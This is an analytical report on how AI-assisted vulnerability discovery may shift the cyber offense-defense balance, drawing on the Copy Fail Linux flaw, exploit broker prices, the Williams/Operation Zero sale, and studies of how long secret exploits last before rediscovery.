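# AI Vulnerability Discovery and the Balance Between Cyber Attack and Defense: What Exploit Prices, Bug Bounties and Patching Times Show

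## How software flaws are found, sold, exploited and fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading another person's files or taking control of their machine. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. People have traded in both for decades. Software makers pay outsiders to report flaws so they can be fixed, governments pay for exploits to get into phones and networks, and criminals buy whatever they can make money from. For most of that time, few specialists could find a serious flaw in well-maintained software and turn it into a reliable exploit, and it often took them months.

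AI systems now do much of this work for a fraction of what those specialists charged. Attackers and defenders can both use them, so it isn't obvious who benefits. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, complain that headlines focus on what the models can do and rarely cover costs and incentives. Those costs and incentives depend on what happens to a flaw from the day a programmer creates it until the last user installs the fix.

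### The life of one flaw

In April 2026 the security firm Theori disclosed a flaw it named Copy Fail in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers. The flaw is a good example because the record of its dates is unusually complete.

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), Theori's own account of the flaw of that name, traces it to kernel changes made years apart. In 2011 developers added an encryption routine that used its caller's output area as scratch space. This did no harm because only the kernel itself called the routine. In 2015 developers opened more of the kernel's encryption functions to ordinary programs, which could now hand over a file by pointing to the kernel's in-memory copy of it. The same year they converted the 2011 routine to a new interface, after which it wrote four of its scratch bytes just past the end of the output. That was still harmless because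 input and output sat in separate places. In 2017 an optimization joined the two, so the stray bytes could land in the kernel's copy of a file that the user could read but not change. Anyone with an ordinary account could then alter a program that runs with administrator rights, and so become administrator.

For the next nine years Copy Fail was a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not patched. The term also refers to an exploit of such a flaw. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone found it earlier and kept quiet. A bug's age shows only how long it went unpatched in public code, as Pesoli and colleagues point out, and contractors, brokers and private labs have searched the same mature code for more than two decades. Rediscovery is when a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone else already holds in secret. The discovery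 rate is the chance per year that a given party finds a given hidden vulnerability.

The publicly known discovery of Copy Fail began with Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, who had already studied this part of the kernel and suspected that its handling of in-memory files was a neglected source of flaws. He wrote a short prompt to that effect for Xint Code, an AI scanning tool that Theori sells. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe finding. That time has been widely repeated, but it leaves out the earlier research Lee used to decide where to look, and Theori has a commercial reason to favor the short figure.

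Such a scan produces candidate reports, which describe suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has yet confirmed. Many are never confirmed. Pesoli and colleagues analyze one campaign in which the AI company Anthropic submitted 112 reports on the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities.

Writing an exploit is a separate job from finding the flaw. A flaw that crashes a program may give an attacker no control over it, and an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail on a real machine with different settings. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, found a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once someone had a usable vulnerability. Copy Fail was an easy case. Theori's exploit was a 732-byte script that ran unchanged on all four versions of Linux the firm tried.

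At this point a finder can sell the flaw, use it, keep it secret or report it. Theori reported it to the Linux kernel's security team on March 23, 2026, and the developers committed a fix to the main source code on April 1. But most people get Linux from a distribution, a packaged version such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distribution has to build and release its own update. On April 29 Theori published the flaw and its exploit. No distribution had shipped a fixed kernel as of that day, according to *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026) from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions. Until a fixed kernel was available, administrators could switch off the affected component.

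Copy Fail was now an N-day, a vulnerability that is public and usually patched but still present on machines that have not been updated. Attacks followed at once, and a UCLA notice (2026) relayed reports of them on April 30. The next day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to SC Media. A flaw qualifies when there is public evidence that attackers have used it. Federal civilian agencies had until May 15 to deal with it, according to CyberInsider. The big distributions released their updates, but every administrator then had to install one.

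Two measures summarize this sort of history, and each can be counted in more than one way. Time-to-exploit runs from a patch or public disclosure to the first observed attack, and it is negative when the attack came first. For Copy Fail, it was one day from disclosure or 29 days from the April 1 fix. Time-to-patch can mean the time until a fix exists or the time until users have installed it. Copy Fail's fix existed nine days after the report, but 38 days after the report most users still had nothing to install. For four of those weeks, the fix was in public source code, where an attacker who read it closely could have worked out the flaw.

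Publication also led other people to look for similar flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits, soon counted at least five recent Linux flaws of this type. People had used AI to find many of them, in some cases after giving their models the original discovery.

### Four things with four prices

Copy Fail turns an ordinary account into an administrator's account, so an outside attacker must first get an account some other way. Hardened targets take many more steps to break into, so attackers use an exploit chain, which combines several exploits to get from first contact to full control. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone kit with 23 exploits that formed five such chains. One exploit ran the attacker's code in the browser when the victim opened a web page. Others defeated a protection built into the chip, escaped the restricted area where the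 browser runs, and took over the core of the operating system.

Much of the confusion about what "a bug" costs comes from treating links and chains as the same merchandise. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, separates four objects of sale. (Ellis founded Bugcrowd, a firm that runs bug bounties for other companies.)

| Object | What the buyer gets | Who usually pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flaw | Knowledge of a defect, which may or may not be exploitable | Software makers |
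| The partial exploit | One working step, such as the ability to write to protected memory | Brokers and firms that assemble chains |
| The full chain | Everything from first contact to control of the device | Governments and surveillance companies |
| Access | The target's messages, location or an open login | Spy agencies, police, criminals |

Apple's rewards for reported flaws rise steeply with what an attacker could do with them. A low-impact flaw earns $1,000. A web-page attack that runs code in the browser and then escapes the browser's sandbox earns up to $300,000. Extending that chain to run unapproved code with any permissions the attacker chooses raises the award to $1 million. The top award, before bonuses, is $2 million, for a chain that takes over a phone remotely without any action by its owner. Apple pays less for components that don't work together as a chain.

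Buyers can also pay for access instead of an exploit. According to a US indictment cited by Ellis, i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. A customer who wants to read someone's email has no particular reason to care whether the contractor used a zero-day or a stolen password.

Even specialists confuse the price of a single flaw with the price of a full exploit chain. Bugcrowd's post on Copy Fail placed the flaw at the top of a broker's price range of $10,000 to $7 million. But Ellis lists the $7 million as that broker's offer for a full iPhone chain, and Copy Fail is a single Linux flaw. The closest comparable figure is old. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $45,000 for Linux 0-Days* reported that the broker Zerodium normally paid up to $30,000 for this class of Linux flaw, and had raised the maximum to $45,000 until the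 end of March 2018. A flaw as reliable as Copy Fail might well have sold for more in 2026, though probably for far less than an iPhone chain.

### Three kinds of buyer

Software makers buy flaws to fix them, usually through bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A maker mostly wants enough evidence to reproduce the problem and judge how bad it is, and does not need an exploit that avoids detection. Once the fix reaches users, the flaw is worth little to anyone else.

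Governments want a way in that works every time and that nobody notices for years. They build some of their exploits themselves and buy others. The CIA had bought four of the 14 iPhone exploits that appeared in its leaked documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. Governments often buy through an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments and their contractors. An exclusive sale costs more. If the sale isn't exclusive, another customer may use the exploit carelessly and expose it, so each customer has a reason to use it soon. Even an exclusive buyer can't be certain that the broker or the original researcher hasn't sold the exploit to someone else.

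A government also has its own computers and citizens to protect, and both remain exposed to every flaw it keeps secret. Ablon, presenting the RAND research at a security conference, listed the interests that affect the decision to keep or disclose a flaw: defense, intelligence and police work, commerce, and relations with allies.

Criminals want money and are the least particular about method. Ellis describes ransomware crews, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, as indifferent between stolen passwords, N-days and zero-days so long as they get in. Old flaws are therefore still profitable. In May 2026 the security firm Positive Technologies relayed two advertisements from criminal markets, both for exploits that turn an ordinary Linux account into an administrator's. *Sale of a Linux 0-day Vulnerability* (2026) lists an asking price of $170,000 for a flaw with no patch, while *Sale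 of a 1-day Linux vulnerability* (2026) lists another seller's price of $9,000 for a flaw that already had one. The two flaws differ, and sellers may not get what they ask, so the gap only loosely indicates how much a patch lowers an exploit's value.

Exploits also pass from one kind of buyer to another. In February 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group first found a customer of a surveillance company using parts of the Coruna exploit kit. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites, where it emptied cryptocurrency wallets. Google's analysts don't know how the kit changed hands, but they suspect a second-hand market. Apple had patched the flaws that let the kit in long before the criminals used it. It therefore worked only on iPhones that had not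 been updated since 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, but there were evidently enough of these to make the thefts worthwhile.

### From prices and dates to a forecast

The offense-defense balance is how much harm attackers can do for a given effort, compared with how much effort defenders need to prevent it. It differs from target to target. A factory controller that nobody has updated since installation can be much easier to attack than a phone that updates itself overnight, even if their software is of the same quality.

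Cheaper discovery helps both defenders and attackers. A software maker that finds a flaw first can remove it for every user, which denies it to every attacker. But an attacker needs only one flaw that still works on one machine worth breaking into, and cheaper discovery does little by itself to shorten the long delay between the release of a fix and its installation. The forecasting question is therefore who gains if AI cuts the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, against which targets, and for how long. Any advantage could be temporary, since attackers might do well for a few years while makers work through a backlog of old flaws, and then have fewer left to use.

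Direct evidence is scarce because spies and criminals don't publish accounts of their work, but some indirect evidence is public. Brokers have to advertise what they pay for exploits to attract researchers. Bounty schedules are also public, as are the dates of patches and of many first attacks. One can try to infer harm from this evidence in steps. A change in price suggests a change in the cost of making exploits, a lower cost gives more people a reason to use them, and more use means more harm.

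Price and production cost can change independently. Pesoli and colleagues write the price of any of these goods as *P = f(U, S, X, R, A)*, where *U* is usefulness to the buyer, *S* scarcity, *X* exclusivity and other operational demands, *R* legal and disclosure risk, and *A* the available substitutes. Production cost is not a separate term, but it affects scarcity by limiting supply. An exploit could become much cheaper to make while its price stayed the same because buyers wanted it more, or its price could drop because a spy agency found an easier route to the same messages. Published offers also differ from completed sales, so Ellis treats a broker's price sheet as an outer bound.

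Cheaper exploits don't give attackers a reason to switch to them if another way in, such as buying a working password, still costs less. In Verizon's 2025 breach data, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, by abusing login credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%.

An attacker with a good exploit still has to reach unpatched victims and turn the access into money or intelligence, while defenders adjust. The resulting harm is also hard to count. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the best exploits are mostly used by actors, and against targets, that never appear in ordinary breach statistics. Copy Fail has a recorded date of first attack because its finders announced it and people were watching for attacks. If an intelligence service had secretly used it in 2019, the public record would probably look the same.

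## What brokers and governments pay for exploits

Most public exploit prices are offers, which do not commit the buyer to pay. Completed sales usually become public because something went wrong for the people involved, such as a prosecution or a leak. News stories often quote offers and sale prices together, and the offers tend to be far larger.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists about 150 prices that AI research agents compiled, ranked by quality of evidence. Court-confirmed sales come first, then leaked contracts, then amounts that governments disclosed. Brokers' published offers come sixth of eight, above only forum advertisements and industry estimates. That order makes sense, but the list contains mistakes. For example, it gives October 2025 as the sentencing date in its best-documented case, but the seller had only pleaded guilty by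 then. An amount found only in this list therefore deserves less trust than one from a court record.

### Eight exploits sold to a Russian broker

The seller in that case was Peter Williams, an Australian executive at Trenchant. Trenchant, a division of the US defense contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025. On February 24, 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

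Prosecutors did not name the broker, but on the day of the sentencing other parts of the government identified it as Operation Zero, a St. Petersburg firm. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on the firm in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026). Operation Zero has bought and sold exploits since 2021 and markets them to customers outside NATO, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*.

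Officials have given two totals for the eight sales. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) puts them at $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, while the US attorney in Washington spoke of "up to $4 million". The totals differ because, according to court papers, the contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, but he had received about $1.3 million in upfront payments by the time the FBI caught him. The journalist Kim Zetter went through those papers on her news site, Zero Day, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* and, at greater length, in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Her reports give amounts for three of the contracts.

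| Contract signed | What he sold | Promised payment | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | Item 1 | About $240,000 | More once the broker confirmed that it worked, and for updates |
| December 2023 | Item 2 | $2 million | In line with an offer the broker had advertised that September |
| June 2025 | Item 8 | $500,000 | $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000 |

These three contracts add up to $2.74 million. If the total was a little over $4 million, the other five come to about $1.3 million, or roughly $250,000 each. On that total, the largest contract made up about half of what the broker promised.

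The contracts generally promised an upfront payment once the broker had checked that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. If the software's maker patched the flaw, Williams could earn more by supplying a version that got around the patch. In one contract he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes the same arrangement, with an initial payment and periodic payments for support.

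It's hard to tell whether Williams got a normal price. He sold under a false name, John Taylor, and Zetter reports that it isn't clear whether Operation Zero knew who he was or where the code came from. The tools weren't exclusive, since Trenchant also sold them to its own customers. His lawyer, arguing for a lighter sentence, told the court that Williams had sold only the tools he believed least likely to do harm, which may have been less valuable. But prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rate on the open market.

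The tools were worth much more to Trenchant than to Williams. He told the FBI that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about $35 million, apparently in lost revenue, and prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution. Zero Day later reported that the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, which is still two and a half times what the broker had promised him for all eight tools. That figure isn't a market price, because the evidence behind it is sealed and Williams's lawyer complained that he had little chance to test it. But a developer can sell the same tool to several governments, and a broker can also resell what it buys. The Treasury found that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user, as Hansen reported in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams also noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the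 Russians. A researcher may therefore receive only a small part of what an exploit's eventual users pay in total.

### Leaked contracts and older sales

After court records, the best evidence is the internal emails and accounts leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments and bought exploits to install it. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich analyzed the exploit deals in the leak, and *Confirmed Historical Prices* cites his analysis for the amounts. Hacking Team bought three exploits for Adobe Flash, then a common browser add-on, from one Russian seller for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. All three sales were non-exclusive. Hacking Team agreed to pay half the price of the first exploit at once and the rest in two monthly installments.

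Two exclusive purchases from other sellers give some idea of how far buyers could bargain. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000, a discount of about 20%, and $95,000 for a Windows exploit initially priced at $150,000, a discount of about 37%.

Buyers and sellers had little reason to trust each other, and Loeb (2016), describing Tsyrklevich's analysis, reports a high level of distrust in the emails. A buyer who examines an exploit closely enough to judge it has learned most of what the seller has to sell, so buyers generally have to pay first. Claudia d'Antoine, who heads an offensive-security firm, makes this point in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), comparing the customer to someone who orders a rock without being able to specify or inspect it. Paying in installments gives the buyer some protection. In the Hacking Team deals, according to Tech Monitor,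 payments could stop if the exploit turned up in use elsewhere, which gave the seller a reason not to sell it twice.

Prices in earlier deals varied even more. In 2007 the American researcher Charlie Miller published an account of selling a Linux exploit to the US government. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, he turned down $10,000 from one agency. Another offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked against a particular version of Linux, and he eventually took $50,000 without that condition. The highest bid was eight times the lowest. Miller had no published prices to compare the bids with, and sellers like him can't wait long for a better one, because a patch may make the exploit worthless the next day.

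Some sellers hire an agent, who takes a commission. In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15%, so the developer received $212,500. Another broker, Maor Shwartz, said his commission was 15% to 17%. Operation Zero instead buys exploits itself and resells them at prices it doesn't publish.

Government spending figures are harder to turn into a price per exploit. A leaked US budget for 2013 allotted $25.1 million to the National Security Agency's covert purchases of software vulnerabilities, but didn't give the number it bought. *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates 100 to 600 purchases by dividing the budget by assumed prices of $40,000 to $250,000, so its estimate can't be used to work out the actual price. Mexico disclosed that it spent $61 million on 31 contracts for Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli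 company NSO Group, but that paid for a complete surveillance product in which the exploits were only one part. A more specific figure comes from press reports that the FBI paid the firm Azimuth $900,000 in 2016 for a way past the passcode of one iPhone model. The FBI needed it for a phone it already had, so it is a different product from an exploit chain that breaks into a phone remotely.

### Published offers from 2012 to 2025

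Offers are weaker evidence than any of these sales, but they cover more years. In 2012 Forbes published a chart of reported price ranges for exploits of different products. The prices assumed that the exploit worked on the latest version and that the seller dealt with only one buyer and didn't tell the maker. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats some of these ranges and adds that they may not reflect the market's true value, because many of the largest purchases probably happen in closely vetted settings.

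In November 2015 the broker Zerodium published a price list. Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, joked that he was breaking the first rule of the business, according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. Other brokers followed. The table gives the top offers for breaking into a phone. The Crowdfense figures come from Pesoli and colleagues, the 2012 ranges from *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web*, Operation Zero's 2023 offer from Zero Day, and most of the other amounts from *Confirmed Historical Prices*.

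| Date | Published by | iPhone | Android |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Forbes (estimates) | $100,000 to $250,000 | $30,000 to $60,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | Up to $500,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Up to $2 million | Up to $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million | Up to $5 million |
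| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| August 2025 | Advance Security Solutions | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |

Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, also offered up to $9 million for a zero-click exploit chain delivered by text message, which takes over a phone without any action by its owner. *Treasury sanctions Russian zero day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026) confirms the $20 million offer from Advance Security Solutions, then a new broker in the United Arab Emirates. The US sanctioned the company on the same day as Operation Zero.

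People who cite the growth of exploit prices often use a figure of about 44% a year, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* attributes to a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*. The figure describes brokers' published ceilings, so it measures advertising and not sales. One can check whether it is plausible from the table. If the top offer goes from *P₀* to *P₁* in *n* years, its yearly growth is

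*g = (P₁ / P₀)^(1/n) − 1*

For the iPhone, the rise from $500,000 in 2015 to $2 million in 2019 is 41% a year, close to the published number. From the top of the 2012 range to Crowdfense's $7 million in 2024, the rise is 32% a year. Android prices rose 45% a year over the same 12 years, but growth was much faster before 2020. From 2019 to 2024 the top Android offer only doubled, which is 15% a year.

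The 44% annual growth rate fits some offers in some years but is a poor basis for extrapolation. At that rate, Zerodium's $2 million for an iPhone exploit in 2019 would have become $12.4 million by 2024, when Crowdfense offered at most $7 million. Operation Zero's offer was well above the projection in 2023 and far below it in 2025. The estimated growth rate therefore depends more on which broker is used for the final year than on any change in iPhones.

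The type of exploit being priced also changed. The 2012 figures were a journalist's estimates for an unspecified type of iPhone exploit. By 2019, Zerodium's top price was for an exploit chain that needed no action by the victim and stayed on the phone after a restart. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the highest prices go to chains that meet many such conditions at once, and that prices rise as a platform becomes harder to exploit. Some of the growth in offers therefore reflects better defenses, since Apple and Google made their phones harder to break into and buyers had to pay for the extra work.

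Phone exploit prices are also a poor guide to the whole market. Many attackers would rather break into the firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet. Trend Micro argues in *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* that exploits for these devices are significantly underpriced for the access they give. Trend Micro sells security products and runs Pwn2Own, the hacking contest whose prizes it uses as a benchmark, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, its argument is a useful warning that a high price doesn't necessarily mean more potential damage. An iPhone exploit chain may cost millions because few people can build one, while a cheap exploit for a badly made gateway can give an attacker access to a whole company's network.

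### From the advertised price to the money paid

The usual example of the gap between offers and sales compares Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the $1.3 million that Williams received for eight exploits. Williams received an average of $162,500 per exploit, and the offer was more than 120 times that average. *Confirmed Historical Prices* treats this gap as the most important number in the study of exploit prices.

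That number is misleading because the two figures are for different goods. The $20 million was the top price for a full chain against a phone. Williams sold components, and prosecutors have never said what they attack. Trenchant sold its products both as complete tools with many components and as separate pieces. Comparing the two figures treats a component as a full chain, a mistake Bugcrowd also made with Copy Fail.

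The gap has two parts. First, the average contract promised Williams about $500,000, a fortieth of $20 million, probably mostly because the goods were different. Second, he received only about a third of what the contracts promised, because he was paid in stages and the FBI confronted him in August 2025, before the last installment for Item 8 was due. The second part may be overstated, since Zetter points out that the court papers give only his upfront payments, so he could have collected more.

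Only Item 2 allows a close comparison between an offer and a contract. The court papers describe its $2 million price as consistent with what Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier, so the broker agreed, at least on paper, to roughly what it had offered in public. Item 1's contract price of $240,000, from April 2022, may have been higher than anything Operation Zero was then advertising. It was higher if *Confirmed Historical Prices* is right that the broker's maximum before September 2023 was $200,000, but Zero Day describes $200,000 as the bottom of the range offered that month, which went up to $20 million.

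These contracts don't fit well with a rule of thumb in the same list, that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised ceilings. The list credits this rule to Dellago and his co-authors too. The Hacking Team discounts can't confirm the rule, because they were reductions from sellers' asking prices, not from buyers' offers. With so few sales on record, estimating a price as a fixed fraction of a published ceiling gives a false sense of precision.

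People in the trade are still skeptical of the advertised maximum prices. The hosts of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, interviewing Mark Dowd, recalled a conference slide he had made about Zerodium's offer of "up to" $2.5 million for an Android exploit. Dowd, who co-founded Azimuth, one of the two firms that became Trenchant, used it to point out that "up to" meant the actual payment could be much lower. The researcher Max Smeets told Tech Monitor that it is hard to know what brokers really pay or what they manage to sell. Advertising a high maximum costs a broker nothing until someone delivers an exploit that meets every condition, and in the meantime it attracts researchers with less valuable exploits to sell.

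Payment in stages matters for AI because it can hide a fall in value. Take Item 8, with $300,000 at first and two later payments of $100,000, and assume that the later payments stop if the exploit stops working. Let *q* be the chance that a working exploit survives from one payment date to the next. The seller can then expect

*300,000 + 100,000q + 100,000q²*

dollars. The following values of *q* are illustrative. If *q* is 0.95, the seller expects about $485,000. If AI-assisted bug hunting by the software's maker brought *q* down to 0.5, the same contract would be worth $375,000. The price in the contract would still be $500,000, and an observer who saw only that figure would conclude that nothing had changed. The buyer would have lost much more than the seller, having paid most of the money for an exploit that might not last until the next installment. Buyers would presumably respond by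 cutting the upfront share, and such a change in terms could come well before any change in advertised prices.

### No price series for 2026

No known public series of exploit prices covers 2026, when AI-assisted discovery became common. The last contract with a known price is Williams's, signed in June 2025, and the latest offers in the table are from August 2025. Ellis, writing in 2026, still gave $7 million as the top offer for an iPhone chain, the same as Crowdfense's 2024 figure. Brokers may have revised their prices privately or published a list that attracted no attention.

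Newer research on the market hasn't filled the gap in price data. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a 2026 study of the middlemen who trade in exploits, draws on anonymous interviews from the fall of 2025. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied exploit advertisements on criminal forums from January to October 2026 and found that 32% were for Microsoft products, according to Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026). But a count of advertisements doesn't track prices over time, and spy agencies buy most of their exploits elsewhere.

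D'Antoine's August 2026 essay is the closest thing to a seller's statement from this period. She argues that an exploit for heavily studied software is now only a "half-day", worth as much as any zero-day for a short time before competitors or the software's maker are likely to find the same flaw. She expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few. She gives no prices, and her company would benefit if customers accepted that they must buy faster and work more closely with suppliers. Her essay is still useful evidence of what buyers now worry about, including whether their rivals already own the same exploit.

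Even a new price list would be hard to interpret. A lower offer could mean that exploits had become cheaper to make, or that buyers expected each one to stop working sooner. The sanctions of February 2026 complicate the comparison further, because they hit both of the brokers that had advertised $20 million. An unchanged list would be even less informative, because a broker has little reason to lower a maximum price that it seldom has to pay.

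A few dated contracts with payment schedules would be better evidence, but they could take years to become public. Williams signed his first contract in April 2022, and the public learned of it three and a half years later.

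## Why a secret exploit is worth what it is, and how rediscovery lowers its value

Prices from 2026 are missing, but we can still estimate what a secret exploit should be worth to its holder. Its value depends largely on how long it will keep working. When more people search the same software, someone else finds the same flaw sooner. AI can therefore lower an exploit's value by increasing the amount of searching, even if it doesn't make the exploit easier to build.

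### A simple valuation

Suppose an exploit gives its owner a benefit worth *b* dollars for each year that it works. For a spy agency, *b* might be what the next-best way of reading the same messages would cost. Exploits of this kind stop working at a yearly rate *h*, for example because someone reports the flaw and the maker patches it. If that rate is constant, the average life is 1/*h* years. The discount rate *r* is how much less the owner values a benefit for each year of waiting. The chance that the exploit still works after *t* years is *e^(−ht)*, and a dollar that arrives then is worth *e^(−rt)* dollars today. Adding up the expected benefit over all future years gives

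*V = b / (h + r)*

Owners also pay for maintenance. A routine update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw, by rearranging memory or adding a protection, so someone has to test the exploit after every release. Ellis, drawing on Mark Dowd's talks, argues that on the hardest targets the cost of maintenance exceeds the combined cost of discovery and development within 12 to 18 months. Operation Zero promised to pay Williams $10,000 a month for support, which covered this kind of work.

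Using an exploit can also expose it. If *m* is the yearly maintenance cost, *d* the yearly rate at which use leads to detection, and *L* the further loss when that happens, the value becomes

*V = (b − m − dL) / (h + r + d)*

The loss *L* can be large because a captured exploit may reveal who used it and help defenders recognize the same group's other operations. *L* also depends on who owns the exploit. Ellis cites research on Chinese state hacking that describes elite teams using an exploit first and then passing it to less skilled teams, often after someone has detected it. Detection is a smaller loss for such a system than for an agency that would have to retire the exploit.

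In an illustrative case, an exploit with a benefit of $1 million a year, *h* = 0.145 and *r* = 0.05 is worth $5.1 million if it costs nothing to maintain and nobody ever detects it. Maintenance of $300,000 a year lowers the value to $3.6 million. Adding a detection rate of 0.2 a year and a loss of $500,000 on detection lowers it further, to $1.5 million.

### How long secret exploits lasted before AI

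The value of 0.145 for *h* comes from the 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart. They obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from one group of exploit developers whose identity they concealed. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The collection is therefore probably the closest public match to a spy agency's stock, although it omits another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

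For each exploit, the RAND team recorded when the group had found the flaw, then searched advisories, mailing lists and other public records for signs that anyone else had disclosed it. They had the necessary dates for 127 exploits. Many of these were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so the team used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

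| Measure | RAND's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Average life | 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) |
| Median life | 5.1 years |
| Time by which a quarter had died | 1.5 years |
| Time by which three quarters had died | 9.5 years |
| Yearly loss rate, *h* | 0.145 (95% confidence interval 0.113 to 0.186) |
| Share of the stock that others found and disclosed in a typical year | 5.76% |
| Time to build an exploit from a known flaw | Median 22 days, range 1 to 955 |

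The average of 6.9 years is partly an extrapolation, calculated by assuming that the surviving exploits would keep dying at the same rate. A constant rate of 0.145 implies that 13.5% of exploits die within the first year, but 26 of the 127, or about 20%, did. In each of the next four years, about a tenth of the remaining exploits died. A new exploit was therefore a riskier purchase than the average suggests.

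For software that somebody still maintains, 0.145 is a better estimate of *h* than the 5.7% a year that people often use. The 5.7% is a share of the whole stock, including exploits for abandoned products that nobody will ever patch and for old versions of programs that have since changed. The survival estimate behind 0.145 leaves those exploits out. Using 5.7% as *h* would also imply an average life of about 17 years, which contradicts the study's own estimate.

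Even 0.145 is probably too low as a measure of how fast exploits stop being useful. It counts only public disclosures, so it misses cases where a rival agency found the same flaw and kept it secret. It also leaves out exploits that stopped working on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw. This happened to 21 of the 207 exploits, and developers told the RAND team that such rewrites disabled more of their exploits than rediscovery did. One team preferred this to happen after about 18 months, because customers would then need a new exploit.

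### Why another study found more rediscovery

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) tried to measure how often such coincidences happen. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it to the software's maker.

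Their first version, from July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year and was wrong about Chrome. A blog post, *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), examined the 468 Chrome records they had counted as duplicates and found that most came from Google's automated testing system, which had reported the same flaw more than once. The post put the true share at about 1.3%. Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the error in *What You See Is What You Get*, and the team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. Their revised results, from October 2017, follow.

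| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The revised Chrome figure is still much higher than the blog post's, partly because the post counted only duplicates that had received an official vulnerability number. Herr and colleagues also count cases in which an outsider and Google's testing system found the same flaw, reasoning that attackers can run similar tools. Including these cases seems right for a study of what attackers might find.

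The gap between 12.7% and RAND's 5.7% has several causes. Professionals had chosen RAND's exploits for secret use, and about 60% were for closed-source products. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in open-source software that people had chosen to report, and many of those may have been easier to find. This fits the figures Bugcrowd gave them, in which 16.9% of the most severe flaws on its platform had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. The RAND team also measured how often the public found what one private group already had, whereas Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if any two parties reported it.

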